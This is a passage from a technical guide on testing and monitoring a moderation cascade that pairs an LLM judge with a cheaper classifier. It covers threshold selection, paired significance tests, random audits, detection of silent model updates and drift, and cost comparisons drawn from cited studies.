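| Cascade, threshold chosen on other claims | 74.10% | 19.2% | $2.92 |
| Cascade, best threshold for these claims | 75.82% | 20.2% | $1.62 |
| Perfect deferral | 82.91% | 12.1% | $1.60 |

The cascade costs a third as much as Astra but 61 times as much as Jev. Its gain over Jev is 0.83 points, with a 95% interval from −3.4 to 4.9. A report that left out the row for Jev would make the cascade look much better.

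Deferring claims by Jev's confidence also did little better than deferring them at random. When about 31% of claims went to Astra, the cascade scored 74.01% with confidence-based deferral and 73.36% with random deferral. Confidence-based deferral scored 0.65 to 2.51 points higher at all six deferral rates that Do Rosario and Atef tried, but 495 claims are too few to rule out chance. Most of the saving came from calling Astra less often.

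The two models were nearly equal in accuracy, but Jev approved far more unsupported claims than the other model. Accuracy alone doesn't show this difference, so the forum's operator should count missed violations and false alarms separately for every system in the comparison.

### Choosing and testing the threshold on different posts

If an operator tries many thresholds on the test posts and reports the best result, part of that result is luck. To measure how much, do Rosario and Atef divided the claims into five parts, chose a threshold on four of them and applied it to the fifth, until every claim had a verdict from a threshold chosen without it. They repeated this with 200 different divisions. The average accuracy was 74.10%, 1.72 points lower than when they chose and tested the threshold on the same claims, and the cost was 80% higher.

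Of the 1,000 thresholds the procedure produced, 669 were 0.80 and 253 were the highest available. A threshold of 0.80 sends 17% of the claims to Astra, and the highest sends 65%, so a slightly different sample could lead an operator to build a very different system.

Rao and Callison-Burch had a similar problem. They used half of their items to set thresholds at which a cascade from Jev to an LLM matched the best LLM judge. On the six panels where such a cascade appeared to save money, it matched that judge on the other half of the items only 46% to 64% of the time.

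The more settings an operator tunes, the more luck can inflate the results on the questions used for tuning. Bouchard selected cascades on half of the questions and tested them on the rest. Allowing up to five models instead of two can't lower accuracy on the questions used for selection, but in the worst case it lowered accuracy on the test questions by 4.5 points.

If the forum's operator adjusts the threshold because of a disappointing test result, the posts used in that test have become calibration posts, and the next test needs new posts.

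### The acceptance test

The forum's cascade makes 100 fewer errors than the classifier alone, and the operator needs to know whether that could be chance. The two systems can differ only on the 7,000 posts that the LLM keeps:

| Kept posts | Number |
|---|---|
| Both models right | 6,200 |
| Only the LLM wrong | 200 |
| Only the classifier wrong | 300 |
| Both models wrong | 300 |

Posts that both models get right or both get wrong don't favour either system, which leaves 500 that do. If the models were equally good on these, each would be like a coin toss. A paired test, known as McNemar's test, compares the difference between the two counts with the variation that coin tosses would produce:

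**z = (300 − 200) / √(300 + 200) ≈ 4.5**

By convention, a z above about 2 is evidence of a real difference, so the cascade passes. A sample of 1,000 posts would contain about 30 on which only the classifier is wrong and 20 on which only the LLM is wrong. The same formula gives a z of only 1.4, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The operator would need about 3,900 posts for an 80% chance of a significant result.

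A small sample can therefore mislead the operator about the cascade's value. On the deferred posts, the classifier corrects 600 of the LLM's wrong verdicts and overturns 300 right ones, so comparing the cascade with the LLM alone gives a z-score of 10 on all the posts and 3.2 on a sample of 1,000. From the smaller sample, the operator could conclude that the cascade beats the LLM, but not that it beats the much cheaper classifier.

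Labelling only some of the posts makes a larger test less expensive. Once both models have judged all 10,000 posts, people need to label only the 500 kept posts on which the models disagree, as when training a deferral rule. This gives the same z as labelling every post. But the operator still needs labels on a random sample to estimate how many errors either system makes.

Rao and Callison-Burch's results show that a promising gain can rest on little evidence. One of their cascades, from Jev to Gemini, beat the best single judge of the health replies by 2.0 points. Among the pairs that Jev kept, Jev alone was right on 18 and Gemini alone on 10. If the two judges were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur 18% of the time.

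A real gain also has to be worth its price. At the prices quoted earlier, the cascade costs about $1,185 per million posts and the classifier alone costs $33. If the cascade makes one fewer error per 100 posts, the operator pays about 12 cents for each error avoided. It is best to decide how large a gain would justify the LLM before seeing the results, and to run the classifier alone if the test doesn't show a gain that large.

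### A cascade that defers almost everything

In *A Four-Axis Trustworthiness Benchmark for LLM-as-Judge in Principle-Based Regulation*, Sarkar (2026) tested a cascade that judged whether cryptoasset advertisements met broad principles of UK financial regulation, such as being "fair, clear and not misleading". A simple keyword scorer rated each advertisement first. If the score was between 0.4 and 0.6, an open-weight LLM judged the advertisement instead. Sarkar tuned this band on 20 examples and tested the cascade on 80 others.

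| System | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword scorer alone | 53% | 0.152 |
| LLM judge alone | 85% | 0.068 |
| Cascade | 80% | 0.099 |

The cascade deferred 89% of the advertisements because the keyword scores ranged only from 0.39 to 0.66, and most of them fell within the band. Even so, it was less accurate and worse calibrated than the LLM judge alone. The drop in accuracy is about four advertisements and may be due to chance. The worse calibration is easier to explain, because the final scores mix the LLM's scores with those of a poorly calibrated keyword scorer.

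A deferral rate of 89% undermines the case for such a design even if its accuracy holds up. The design can save at most 11% of the calls to the LLM, and it can be more accurate than the LLM only on the items that the keyword scorer keeps.

When the LLM judges first, as in the forum's cascade, a high deferral rate wastes most of its work. If it deferred 8,900 of 10,000 posts, the operator would pay for 10,000 judgements and use only 1,100. Even if all 1,100 were right and the classifier would have been wrong on 10% of those posts, the LLM would prevent only 110 errors. The operator may still choose a high rate deliberately, as with the one-sided exit that sends every dismissal to the classifier, but that cascade also has to perform better than the classifier alone.

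### Random audits of kept verdicts

Once the cascade is running, a team can directly estimate the number of confident errors by having moderators label a random sample of the posts where the LLM's verdict was kept, without showing them that verdict.

On the forum, 500 of 7,000 kept verdicts (7.1%) are wrong. An audit of 400 would find about 29 errors and estimate the error rate to within about 2.5 percentage points either way. The operator would learn that every 10,000 posts produce between about 300 and 700 confident errors. If the rate later rose to 12%, a second audit of the same size would probably detect the change, but it would usually miss a rise to 10%.

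The operator can estimate the error rate among flags more precisely with the same 400 labels by sampling flags and dismissals separately. A simple random sample contains only about 57 flags, so the estimate of their 30% error rate has a margin of error of 12 points. With 200 flags and 200 dismissals, that margin falls to about 6 points. To get the overall error rate, the operator must weight the two rates by how common each verdict is. Dismissals are six times as common as flags, so the overall rate is (30% + 6 × 3.3%) / 7, or 7.1%. Counting errors in the 400 audited posts without weighting would give a misleading 17%.

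Only a random sample of the kept posts can estimate their error rate. Moderators would find errors much faster by checking only the kept posts on which the classifier disagrees with the LLM, since the LLM is wrong on 200 of the forum's 500 such posts. But they would miss the 300 posts on which both models are wrong. Appeals also miss errors, because members complain about bans and rarely about violations that the LLM missed. Disagreements and appeals are still useful for finding errors to fix.

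After labelling a post, the moderator can read the LLM's explanation and record whether the clause it cites exists. This also catches correct verdicts that the LLM justified with an invented clause.

### What can break the settings

*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) notes that providers update a hosted LLM's weights, safety policies and serving software without changing the address that customers use. The model in service may then differ from the model of the same name in the published evaluations, a problem that *Silent Updates* (2026) examines.

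Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, looked for such changes at 189 endpoints, each a single model from a single provider. In more than four months of hourly checks, they found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints. Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models, which users might expect to stay the same, and none affected the 19 endpoints run by OpenAI. None of the providers they contacted about earlier suspected changes confirmed one.

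Their check sends the model the single letter "x", asks for one token in reply and records the probabilities of the most likely tokens. These probabilities vary slightly even when nothing has changed, so the check compares averages over many requests. In laboratory tests it could detect a single step of further training, and hourly checks would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices. However, only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many providers, return token probabilities. An alarm also doesn't show whether the change affects the forum's verdicts.

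To find that out, the operator can keep a fixed set of gold-labelled posts and run the cascade on it again. *RADE* (2026) recommends testing every update on such a regression set, as well as on fresh items of a different kind, and gives a simple measure of change:

**drift = share of items whose outcome differs between the two versions**

After the LLM judges a post, the forum's cascade can keep a flag, keep a dismissal, or defer to the classifier. Suppose an update makes the LLM more confident without changing any of its verdicts, so that 8,500 verdicts are kept instead of 7,000, and 800 of those are wrong instead of 500. The LLM's accuracy is still 85%, so testing accuracy alone would not reveal the change. The drift is 15%, because 1,500 posts that used to go to the classifier no longer do.

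Some drift is normal even when the model hasn't changed. When Rao and Callison-Burch ran GPT-5.6 Luna twice on 82 pairs, it gave the same verdict on only 71. The operator should run the unchanged model twice to measure how much its outcomes vary, then compare later drift with that. If the provider offers fixed versions, requesting one by its full name removes some of the risk of drift. Jev's default name always points to a recent version, so do Rosario and Atef requested a fixed version by its full name.

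Posts change as well as models, for instance when a new game comes out. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) warns that ordinary error alarms miss such shifts, and recommends watching the distribution of outputs instead. The forum can track the share of posts deferred, the share flagged and the spread of confidence scores, all without labels. With 10,000 posts a day and a deferral rate of 30%, chance alone should move the daily rate by less than a percentage point, so a jump to 34% would be worth investigating. But if the LLM is confidently wrong about the new posts, the deferral rate may not change, and only an audit will find the errors.

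People who want to get around a rule adapt to its enforcement, so an error rate measured on old posts may understate the rate on new ones.

### What working systems measure

Walmart uses a cascade of three fine-tuned classifiers to label how well an advertised product matches a shopper's search. It has produced more than 150 million labels. Rokon, Desai and colleagues, in *AutoRelAnnotator*, measured its accuracy separately for each stage:

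| What decides the label | Share of items | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Small classifier | 74.5% | 91.2% |
| Medium classifier | 12.5% | 86.8% |
| Large classifier | 5.9% | 84.5% |
| Vote of all three | 7.1% | 79.2% |

An operator can use figures like these to find out why overall accuracy has fallen. The small classifier could have become less accurate, or more items could have reached the vote. The accounting rule also provides a quick check on the figures. Multiplying each share by its accuracy and adding the results gives 89.4%, slightly more than the 89.1% that the paper reports. The large classifier alone reaches 88.9%, so the cascade's main benefit is halving the amount of computation.

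Rokon and colleagues refit the corrections to their confidence scores every quarter, using a rolling window of 50,000 items, because outdated corrections lower accuracy without any visible sign. They also found that small changes to the input format used in training reduced accuracy by 10% to 15%. If the forum's software began adding a thread's title to each post, the classifier could get worse even with the same model and posts.

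Bachar and colleagues send an LLM's doubtful moderation verdicts to people. They track the number of reviews and compare the total cost with that of trusting every verdict. They estimate that one review costs 64% as much as one uncorrected error. GPT-4o-mini made 135 errors on a test set, and a plain confidence threshold sent 331 verdicts to reviewers. Those reviews cost as much as 212 errors, so reviewing nothing would have been cheaper.

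Their trained confidence score needed only 148 reviews, and they report that it reduced the cost from $127 to $38. But their formula counts the savings from each caught error twice, because it excludes the error from the uncorrected ones and then also subtracts its cost. If each caught error is counted once, the savings roughly equal the cost of the reviews. The forum's reviews are cheaper if a classifier does them, but its operator should still compare the total cost with that of never deferring.

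Zefr's LLM can also answer that the evidence is inconclusive or that the policy doesn't settle the case. The company can send the first kind of case to senior reviewers and use the second kind to improve the policy. On the forum, a rise in posts that the rule doesn't settle would be a reason to rewrite the rule before retraining the classifier.

### Symptoms, causes and checks

| Symptom | Likely causes | What to check |
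|---|---|---|
| The deferral rate jumps or drops | An LLM update, a changed prompt or new kinds of post | Rerun the regression set. If its outcomes are unchanged, read a sample of recent posts |
| The LLM's accuracy is steady, but more kept verdicts are wrong | A shift in the LLM's confidence | Choose and test a new threshold on fresh gold labels |
| Audits find more errors, but the regression set shows no change | New topics or slang, or moderators who now read the rule differently | Group the errors by topic, language and verdict, and have two moderators label a sample |
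| The classifier makes more errors on deferred posts | Posts unlike its training data, or a changed input format | Compare the current input with the training format, then compare both models' errors on the same posts |
| The two models disagree more often on kept posts | A change in either model, or a new topic | Label a random sample of the disagreements to see which model is wrong |
| More explanations cite clauses that don't exist | An LLM update, or a rule missing from the prompt | Inspect the prompt, and search the rule for every quoted clause |
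| The cascade did well in testing but badly in its first weeks | A threshold chosen on the test posts, or test posts unlike real ones | Repeat the acceptance test on a random sample of current posts |
| The cascade no longer beats the classifier alone | A better classifier after retraining, or worse kept verdicts | Label new disagreements on kept posts, and consider dropping the LLM |
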